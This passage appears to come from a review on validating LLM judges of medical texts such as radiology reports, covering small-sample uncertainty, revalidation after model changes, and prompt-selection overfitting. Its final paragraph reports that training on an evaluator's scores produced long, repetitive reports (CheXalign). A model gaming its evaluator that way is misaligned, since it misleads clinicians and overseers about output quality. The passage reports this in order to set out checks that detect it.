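With only 40 reports per hospital, most of the differences between the correlations could be due to chance. Germany's correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.59, which overlaps with the interval for Saudi Arabia's 0.60. Banerjee and colleagues also acknowledge that two physicians is a small number, and only one of the physicians counted the errors in most reports. GPT-4 wrote the candidate reports and also powered the best evaluator, which may have detected GPT-4's edits more easily than it would a real generator's mistakes.

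The design is still useful for a hospital that wants to adopt an evaluator from elsewhere. The hospital could have its own experts rate a sample of local reports, then compare both the correlation and the average score with the published ones.

### When to validate again

A new judge model needs a new test, even if the prompt stays the same. Retesting takes little work if the team has kept its expert-rated texts, because only the judge has to run again. Both versions can judge the same texts, so the team can use the smaller sample sizes for paired tests. The team also needs to know exactly what it tested. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing the model version, prompt, random seed and time with every automated verdict, in a format that hospital record systems already support.

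If a team tries ten prompts on the same test set and keeps the best one, that prompt's score will be too high, so the team should hold back part of the set for the final check.

An evaluator needs to be checked against new expert ratings when it is used on a new type of text, such as text from another language, kind of scan or health system. The Brazilian emergency numbers in the translated HealthBench rubric illustrate this. New ratings may also be needed when the text generator improves. A judge that passed validation on weak drafts may do much worse when both drafts are good, since drafts of similar quality are harder to compare.

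Training on an evaluator's scores calls for the most caution, because it can produce kinds of text that were not in the test set, such as CheXalign's long, repetitive reports. Experts should compare reports from before and after training without knowing which is which, and the team should track report length and at least one metric not used in training. The team should repeat these checks at several points during training so that it can stop if the evaluator's scores are still rising but the experts' ratings are not.
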